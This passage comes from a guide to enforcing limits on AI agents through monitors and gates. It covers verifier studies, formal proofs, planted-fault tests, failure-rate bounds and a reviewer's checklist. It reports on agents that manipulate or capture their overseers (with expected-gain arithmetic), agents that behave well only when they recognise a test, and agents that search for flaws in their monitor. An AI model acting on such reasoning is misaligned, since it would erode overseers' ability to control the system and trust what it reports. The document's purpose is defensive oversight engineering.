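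Establishing η is the hard part, because a test can only give a lower bound on it. In Ray's test, one fixed change to the judges' input raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges. The test used a single threshold, so it does not show that every calibrated judge would fail, but these increases are far above any allowance in the example. Exact rules such as the $10,000 cap are unaffected.

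### The verifier tax

Even without an attacker, an agent whose bad action is refused may not find a good one. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the result mentioned earlier from the survey by Dantas and colleagues, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions but, in most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. The study ran two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, for 2,970 runs. In some runs, the same model also acted as a *verifier*, which checked each proposed action and sent rejected ones back for revision.

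The results below are for the version in which the verifier's instructions included the company's rules. "Safe" means the agent completed the task without breaking any of those rules.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Of all runs, safe | Completed, with verifier | Of all runs, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
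| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier hardly changed how many tasks the agents completed, and GPT-OSS-20B still broke a rule in nearly all the tasks it completed. In most of its violations in the retail tasks, it used an invented customer or order number instead of asking for the real one. The runs with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process. Sah and colleagues call this increase the *verifier tax*.

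They conclude that verifiers are good at spotting violations and that agents are bad at recovering from a refusal, but their own figures suggest that verifiers miss many of the violations that lead to unsafe successes. The runs with a verifier included nearly 290 unsafe successes. After three rejections in a row, the system accepted the agent's next action anyway, which a warden should never do, but this happened in only 28 runs, and only one of those completed its task. The verifier must therefore have approved the violations in almost all of the unsafe successes. The 94% interception rate was for one model on the retail tasks, and it is evidently a poor guide to the violations that decided the outcome.

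Recovery also looks less bad given that these models mostly failed with or without a rejection. Runs with no rejection and no tool error succeeded 21.3% of the time, and runs with only a rejection succeeded 18.7%. Success dropped sharply, to 7.7%, in runs with both a rejection and a tool error.

So the study is better evidence against using a weak model to check itself than against blocking in general. Dantas and colleagues also caution that nobody has replicated it and that stronger models may recover better. Reddy and colleagues tested airline gates that used exact checks and gave the agent a reason for each refusal, and these gates raised the success rate. For the invented numbers, Sah and colleagues propose a similar check, a program that rejects any identifier the agent did not get from an earlier lookup.

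### China's market halts of January 2016

A halt sometimes changes behaviour before it happens. On 1 January 2016 China introduced automatic halts, known as circuit breakers, for its share and index futures markets. All trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m., and its loss reached 7% less than seven minutes after the pause ended. On 7 January it had fallen 5% by 9:42 a.m. and 7% by 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the system the next day. According to SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, the regulator denied that the breakers were the main cause of the slump but blamed a *magnet effect*, in which investors hurry to sell as a halt approaches and so help to trigger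 it.

The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described the mechanism in 1994. A trader who needs to sell would normally spread the orders over time to get a better price. But if a halt may come first, waiting could leave the trader unable to sell, so the trader sells now. When many traders do this, the price falls faster, even if none of them wants the halt or plans around the regulator.

Researchers disagree about whether this happened in China:

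- Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, examined more than 30 million observations of individual shares and found that prices tended to fall further as the market approached a halt. The effect was stronger for the day-long halt than for the 15-minute one.
- Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, studied index futures and found a narrower effect. As a halt approached, further falls became no more likely and volatility stayed stable, but sudden price jumps became more likely. They found no such pattern in a comparison period without breakers, even though the index also moved sharply then.

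American evidence is divided too. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models investors who demand a lower price for shares they may soon be unable to sell. The model predicts that volatility and trading rise as a halt approaches, and US futures data from 2013 to 2020 fit the prediction. But WFE, the exchanges' trade body, studied the four US market halts of March 2020 and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before them. On three of those four days, the market steadied near the trigger for most of the rest of the day, according to a New York Stock Exchange report cited by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy.

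The effect therefore seems to depend on the design. China's first trigger was tighter than the American one of 7%, although China's market was more volatile. It set off a short pause, but a further fall of only two percentage points ended trading for the day. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Hui Chen, one of the model's authors, recommends setting the trigger in proportion to a market's normal volatility.

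A single agent has no crowd to race against, but it may still have a reason to act before a halt it can see coming. This would upset the trigger calculation for a system that keeps moving after a halt. The trading agent discussed earlier had a limit of $1,000,000, a halt that took 5 seconds, losses of up to $20,000 a second and a $300,000 cost of selling, so its trigger was $600,000. If the agent trades harder as the trigger approaches and the losses reach $40,000 a second, the final loss is

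600,000 + (5 × 40,000) + 300,000 = $1,100,000.

The owner should therefore measure the worst-case drift while the warden is running and close to its trigger. Capping the agent's holding also helps. Where refusing one action is enough, blocking is better than halting because the agent has less to gain by hurrying.

### When an agent gains by managing its overseers

A planning agent may try to influence whoever can stop it. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, explains when this would benefit the agent. Suppose an agent's goal is worth 100 to it if nobody intervenes. Its overseers have a 10% chance of stepping in, and an intervention would reduce that value by 50 on average. The possibility of being stopped then lowers the goal's expected value by 0.1 × 50 = 5, whatever the goal is.

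The agent can accept this cost. It can also make itself indispensable, influence the overseers so that they intervene less often, or try to remove their power. Clark compares each option with simple compliance:

gain = q × Δ − c − r × (d′ − d).

Here q is the chance that the attempt works, Δ is how much of the cost it recovers, c is the cost of trying, and r is the chance that it provokes an intervention. That intervention would cost the agent d′, compared with the d = 5 it already expects to lose.

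Suppose an attempt at influence has a 50% chance of recovering 3, takes 0.5 to make, and has a 10% chance of provoking a response that loses the agent 60. The expected gain is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 × 55 = −4.5, so the agent does better to comply. If the chance of provoking a response falls to 1%, the expected gain becomes 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.55 = 0.45, and the agent does better to make the attempt.

The warden therefore relies heavily on detection, which may be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes them harder to oversee.

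The incentive disappears under several conditions:

- The agent expects its overseers to catch its mistakes. If half of their interventions cost it 50 and the other half save it 80, a 10% chance of intervention is worth 0.05 × 80 − 0.05 × 50 = 1.5 to the agent, and it gains by staying stoppable.
- The agent is unsure what its goal should be and treats an intervention as information about it. This also requires overseers whose decisions are reasonably sound.
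- Intervention is already very unlikely. At a 0.5% chance, being stoppable costs only 0.25, which is less than the 0.5 that the attempt costs.
- No available attempt is worth its cost and risk. The agent would still be better off without oversight, but it has nothing to gain by acting on that.

Clark mainly claims that a benevolent goal does not remove the incentive to manipulate overseers. An agent that values human welfare cannot gain by harming everyone, but it might gain by manipulating the few people who can stop it. Clark puts the overseers of frontier AI at roughly 20,000 out of 8.1 billion people, or about 2.5 in a million. If the goal adds up everyone's welfare, and manipulation harms only the people manipulated, the harm counts for at most that share of the goal's value. Manipulation that recovered a thousandth of the goal's value would outweigh the harm 400 times over.

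This result depends on how the goal counts harm, and it fails if the goal forbids manipulation outright or treats unaccountable power as a harm to everyone who lives under it. The calculation also assumes that the goal's full value is about as large as the welfare of the whole population, which would not be true of an agent that pays invoices. Clark acknowledges that the argument shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength, and that researchers disagree about how many real systems meet its conditions.

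Good behaviour and successful manipulation can look the same to an owner, because interventions become rarer in both cases. Clark's test is whether the overseers see the agent's conduct accurately. The agent has earned their trust if they do and they intervene less because its conduct is good, but it has captured them if it has shaped what they see.

The agent can't persuade an exact warden, so the pressure falls on the people who can raise the cap, restart the agent or switch the warden off. They need figures that the agent did not prepare, especially when deciding whether to raise the cap. An owner who has approved several increases in a year should find out who supplied the reasons for each one.

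## Gather evidence that the warden will work

The owner needs evidence about the warden as well as the agent, preferably before the warden guards real money. A proof covers every case in a mathematical model of the warden, while a test can use the real system but covers only some cases.

### What Khan verified in SoundGate

SoundGate, the gate that holds or releases each of an agent's effects, is small enough for extensive verification. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan set out to verify four properties, one for each clause of the barrier contract, and used several methods because each has gaps:

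- A proof tool established the properties for a model that mirrors the gate's code line by line and handles one request at a time.
- A *model checker*, a program that explores every state a model can reach, then allowed requests, decisions and cancellations to arrive in any order. The largest search covered 74,805,201 states in about 29 minutes and found no violation.
- A proof by induction extended the result to any number of runs and effects. It shows that if the properties hold before a step, they also hold after it.
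- A test program gave the model and the real gate the same random sequences, 12 million operations in all, and compared the two after every operation. They never differed.

The first three methods concern a model, but the gate that runs is a different program, so the last method is needed to link the two. Khan describes this link as evidence from testing, not as a proof.

The work also uncovered two defects that ordinary tests had missed. In one, an agent could resubmit a held effect without marking it for approval. The gate released it but kept the old request, so a later approval released it again. In the other, a late rejection left an effect recorded as both released and rejected.

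### What Lean proved about Tether's policy

Tether tracks where data goes as an agent runs commands, and the difficult part is its policy. The policy Sistla and colleagues used in their experiments has 24 rules and many exemptions, and an exemption in one rule might defeat the purpose of another. They therefore stated seven invariants and proved them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One invariant is that an agent starting without secret data never gets any into its working memory, whatever permitted actions it takes.

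This proof is also by induction, so it covers runs of any length. A language model writes the proofs, which is safe because Lean rejects incorrect ones. If an invariant is false, the language model can look for a sequence of permitted actions that breaks it, which the owner can use to find the faulty rule.

The payments warden has a much shorter proof. Each total starts at zero, and the warden releases a payment only if the new total is at most $10,000. So no total ever exceeds $10,000, however many payments the agent proposes.

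### What the proofs leave out

The proof for the payments warden is valid, but it is about the warden's total, not the money the supplier receives, which is what the owner cares about. A supplier can still receive $19,000 in a day. Suppose the agent has paid $9,500 when the supplier issues a credit note for $9,000, and the accounting system records the note as a payment of −$9,000. The warden's total falls to $500 although no money has come back. The agent can then pay another $9,500, which brings the warden's total to exactly $10,000.

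A monitor can also treat a correct reading as a fault. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an American Airlines flight in May 1997. The Airbus A300 had a monitor for faults in the electronics that carried its flight data, and this monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as false data. The aircraft had stalled repeatedly and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor did what its designers had specified, so proving that its code met the specification would not have revealed the problem.

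The third gap is anything the model omits. Tether's proofs assume that Tether correctly recognises each abstract action, such as "copy", but a program can copy a file in many ways. Sistla and colleagues tested this by generating sequences of file operations with known results and carrying out each step by a randomly chosen method. These tests, together with an AI agent told to attack Tether, exposed omissions such as hard links, which give one file a second name. The Lean proofs could not reveal these omissions because they start from the list of actions that Tether has already recognised.

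Both systems also depend on software that nobody verified for the purpose, including the operating system and the compilers. Khan tested one boundary with that software by sending the running gate 180,000 malformed requests, and none caused a release.

### Plant faults to test the checker

If a checker reports no violations, the warden may be correct or the checker may be broken. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) therefore requires every checked rule to come with deliberately broken models that the checker must reject.

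Soni applied the method to Antahkarana, an open system for running agents that can change their own policies. Its central rule is that every action requires a single-use token, which the system issues only after approving that action. The checker explored all 291 states of a small model and found no violation. Soni then made three broken versions of the model. One allowed an action without a token, another let an agent act after its supervisor had stopped it, and the third accepted the same token twice. The checker caught all three and returned the shortest path to each violation, between four and eight steps long. If a later change makes the checker miss one of them, the new release fails its tests.

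Soni continued this through six more releases. The original rules stayed the same while the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. The checkers caught all 40 models with planted faults, but this shows only that they can catch mistakes someone thought of. The models are also small, with at most 291 states, and omit the learned component that scores how risky an action is. Soni wrote the system, the rules and the faults, and acknowledges that the results are self-graded.

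Khan planted five faults in SoundGate's real code, such as swapping "release" and "reject". An exhaustive comparison with the model caught four. The comparison missed the fifth because it sent one request at a time, and that fault mattered only when an approval and a cancellation arrived at almost the same moment. A separate tool that tries every possible timing of two requests caught it. So planting faults can also show which kinds of mistake a test cannot find.

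The owner of the payments warden can do the same in an afternoon. Suppose a programmer changes the warden so that it compares each payment with $10,000 and ignores the total. If the test suite contains only single payments, the broken warden passes, because it correctly allows $9,000 and refuses $11,000. A test that pays $7,500 and then $3,000 to the same supplier catches the fault.

### What a clean test record is worth

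Suppose the warden fails on a fraction p of cases. It then passes n random trials with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This probability is 5% when np is about 3. So if n trials produce no failures, the owner can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about

3 ÷ n.

To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the owner needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number rises to about 47,000.

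The rule gives a sense of how much some of the clean records for SoundGate and Tether establish:

| Clean record | Trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate writes that SoundGate released | 20 | 1 in 7 |
| Harmful runs that Tether blocked | 344 | 1 in 115 |
| Operations on which SoundGate matched its model | 12 million | 1 in 4 million |

These bounds hold only if the trials are a random sample of what the warden will face. Littlewood and Rushby require test cases to occur with the same probabilities as in real operation, and testers to be able to tell reliably whether each result was right. They consider such testing feasible down to a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. Tether's 344 runs came from two benchmarks, so the bound of 1 in 115 applies at best to attacks like those in the benchmarks.

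An adaptive agent's proposals are not a random sample of past payments. Suppose one past payment in a million involved a credit note that lowered the warden's total. A test on 30,000 random past payments would miss this flaw 97% of the time, and the bound of 1 in 10,000 would still be correct for payments like those. But if the company rewards the agent for settling invoices, and payments go through more often after a credit note, the agent may learn to ask suppliers for credit notes. The flaw could then come up every day, and the bound would no longer apply because the agent's proposals would differ from past payments.

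A proof doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every proposal within its model, whoever chooses it. For anything outside the model, the owner can hire people or run other agents to look for flaws. Finding a flaw tells the owner something definite, but the value of finding none depends on how hard they tried. Sistla and colleagues gave their attacking agent ten tasks with up to 15 rounds each, for a maximum of 150 rounds. Even if those had been 150 random trials, a clean record would only have put the success rate below 2%.

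### When the system recognises the test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with a *defeat device*, software that switched the pollution controls fully on during official emissions tests and cut them back on the road. The software detected a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. They had passed their laboratory tests, and more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

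An agent that recognises a test could similarly spoil a test of its warden. If it proposes no violations while people are watching, the warden has nothing to refuse, so a clean record isn't evidence that the warden works. The owner should therefore supply the violations. For example, someone can arrange a dummy account with the bank, submit an $11,000 payment to it on an ordinary working day, and ask the bank whether any money arrived. The owner can't rely on the warden's own log, because a faulty warden might record a refusal and still release the payment.

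A judge may also behave differently when test examples look artificial, so the owner should mix known violations into ordinary traffic. This matters much less for an exact warden, because anyone who read its few dozen lines of code would notice if it checked for tests.

### Test the stop on a schedule

A stop that worked last year may not work today, and nobody will notice until they need it. A certificate may have expired, or an update may have cut the connection between the alarm and the shutdown.

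Engineers estimate this risk from the rate λ at which such hidden faults occur and the interval T between tests. A fault is equally likely to occur at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The fraction of time during which the stop does not work is therefore about

λ × T ÷ 2.

If the stop develops a hidden fault once every 50 years on average, it is out of action 1% of the time with yearly tests and about 0.08% of the time with monthly tests.

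The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and that somebody repairs it at once. Suppose a monthly test presses the stop button and checks that the screen says "halted", but misses a tenth of the faults because it never checks whether payments have stopped. If nobody runs a fuller test for ten years, the missed faults alone make the stop unavailable for an average of

0.1 × 0.02 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1%

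of that time. This is as bad as a full test once a year, so the owner should test the whole path from the alarm to the bank, even if that means testing less often.

The owner can also design the system so that fewer faults stay hidden. If the tools refuse to act whenever the gate does not answer, a crashed gate stops all payments and somebody soon notices. Khan tested this by killing SoundGate mid-session. The next request did not go through, and after a restart the gate still refused to repeat an effect it had released before the crash. With this design, the formula applies only to faults that leave the gate running but working incorrectly.

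The 1% is also an average over time. It is the chance that the stop is not working when a violation happens at a random moment, but an agent that can tell when the warden has failed might choose that moment to violate a limit.

### Multiply the agent's failures by doubts about the warden

The owner cannot combine the evidence about the agent with the evidence about the warden by multiplying their failure rates when both are complex systems, just as this was wrong for two similar judges. If the agent proposes a violation on 1 occasion in 1,000 and the warden misses 1 violation in 1,000, the owner cannot claim that a violation will get through on only 1 occasion in 1 million.

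Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply probabilities when one of the systems is very simple. Littlewood had helped assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station's main protection system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could claim that it was free of faults. The assessors required that it fail no more than 1 in 1,000 times when the reactor needed to shut down. The station also has a much simpler hard-wired system, and either system can shut down the reactor alone.

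A system that simple might be *perfect*, in the sense that it has no design fault that would ever make it fail. Nobody can be certain of this, but an assessor can put a probability on it. Let p be the probability that the complex system fails on a random occasion, and let b be the probability that the simple one is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. Both systems can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect.
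2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does.
3. The simple system is either perfect or imperfect, whatever occasion comes up. Its imperfection therefore gives no information about whether the complex system will fail on this occasion, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

This gives

chance that both fail ≤ p × b.

With p = 1 in 1,000 and b = 1 in 100, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

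Littlewood and Rushby add another 1 in 100,000 for faults that affect both systems, such as a requirement that everyone misunderstood, so their estimate is 2 in 100,000. The added term limits what an owner can claim. If p and b both fell to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would stay near 1 in 100,000.

They illustrate shared faults with an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005, although it had plenty of fuel in its other tanks. The fuel computer in charge could not get its commands to the pumps. A separate monitor checked for low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore that monitor unless both fuel computers had failed. Both the pumping and the warning failed because of the same mistaken criterion for a healthy fuel computer.

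The value of b is a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby consider figures between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed system, but concede that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a way to include doubts about both p and b in the result. If an assessor is 95% confident in the limit on p and 90% confident in the limit on b, the doubts add up to 15%, so the assessor can be 85% confident in the product.

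A single failure in the final tests disproves the claim of perfection. For the same reason, the method cannot apply to a judge, which is known to be imperfect. The bound also does not cover unnecessary stops. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that when such stops are dangerous, as on the American Airlines flight, the chance of imperfection may have to be as low as 1 in a million, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for missed violations.

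### When the agent looks for the flaw

The result concerns random occasions, and its third step fails if the agent can search for flaws in the warden. A fault in a reactor's shutdown system does not make the reactor overheat more often, but an agent that discovers a flaw in its warden may propose violations it would not otherwise have tried, so the flaw makes a violation more likely.

The bound can allow for this. Let q be the chance that, if the warden has a flaw, the agent has found it and uses it on a given occasion. Otherwise the agent proposes a violation with probability p, as before. Leaving out shared faults,

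chance of a violation getting through ≤ b × (q + (1 − q) × p).

With p = 1 in 1,000 and b = 1 in 100, the results are:

| Chance that the agent has found the flaw and uses it (q) | Bound per occasion |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 9,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

Even a 1% chance that the agent will find the flaw makes the bound eleven times worse. If the agent is sure to find it, the good record no longer counts, and the owner can rely only on the 99% chance that the warden has no flaw.

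Time has a similar effect even if the agent never searches. Over 1,000 random occasions, an agent that proposes a violation on 1 in 1,000 has a 63% chance of proposing at least one. If the warden has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the chance that a violation gets through is up to 0.63%. With more occasions, this upper bound rises toward 1% but never exceeds it, because a perfect warden lets nothing through.

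An owner with a limited budget should therefore spend it on making the warden simpler and proving more about it. Lowering b from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 improves every row of the table a hundredfold, whereas training the agent to propose a tenth as many violations does not improve the last row.

In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the method to a "quasi-perfect" simple system, one that may fail but hardly ever does. This is useful for a reactor, where nothing searches for the rare case that fails. But an agent might find that case and repeat it, so the owner should count a quasi-perfect warden as imperfect against an agent.

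### A checklist for judging a warden

Ray proposes a minimum standard for what a warden's builder should report. Questions 1 to 4 below follow that standard, and the rest cover the connections between components, the halt and the evidence.

1. What is the rule, and what information does the warden trust? The builder should state the rule in the language that the warden enforces, and list the exact checks and the trusted records. For the payments cap, these include the definition of a recipient, the treatment of credit notes and the source of the clock.
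2. What are the miss rate and the false-block rate at the setting that will be in use? An overall score such as the AUC doesn't answer this, because it averages over settings that the owner will never use. An exact warden should miss nothing within its rule, but its builder should still report how many legitimate payments it refuses.
3. Can the agent tell when the warden has refused something, and how does it respond? The builder should run the same tasks with blocking on and off, and report any violations that occur only when it is on.
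4. If a judge is involved, where did its calibration examples come from? The builder should explain why future violations will resemble them, and give a verified limit on how far an attacker could raise the miss rate. Without such a limit, the certificate doesn't cover attacks.
5. Can anything reach the world without passing the warden? Ask for a list of everyone and everything that holds a credential for the bank, and watch somebody try to pay without going through the warden.
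6. What happens after a halt? The builder should give the longest delay before the halt takes hold, the worst loss during that delay, and the state in which the system can then stay. The measurements should come from a system close to its limit, with the agent running.
7. What do the warden and the agent share, and who can change a limit or restart the agent? Data feeds, models, logins and managers all count. Nobody who gains from the agent's results should be on the list of people who can raise the cap.
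8. What did somebody prove, and about what? A proof may concern the policy, a model of the warden or the code that runs. Ask what connects the proof to the running code, and which components everyone simply trusts.
9. Which planted faults did the tests catch, and who chose them? Ask to plant one yourself.
10. When did somebody last trigger the stop in normal operation, and how did they confirm that it had worked? The answer should include a date, the time the halt took and confirmation from outside the system, such as a statement from the bank.
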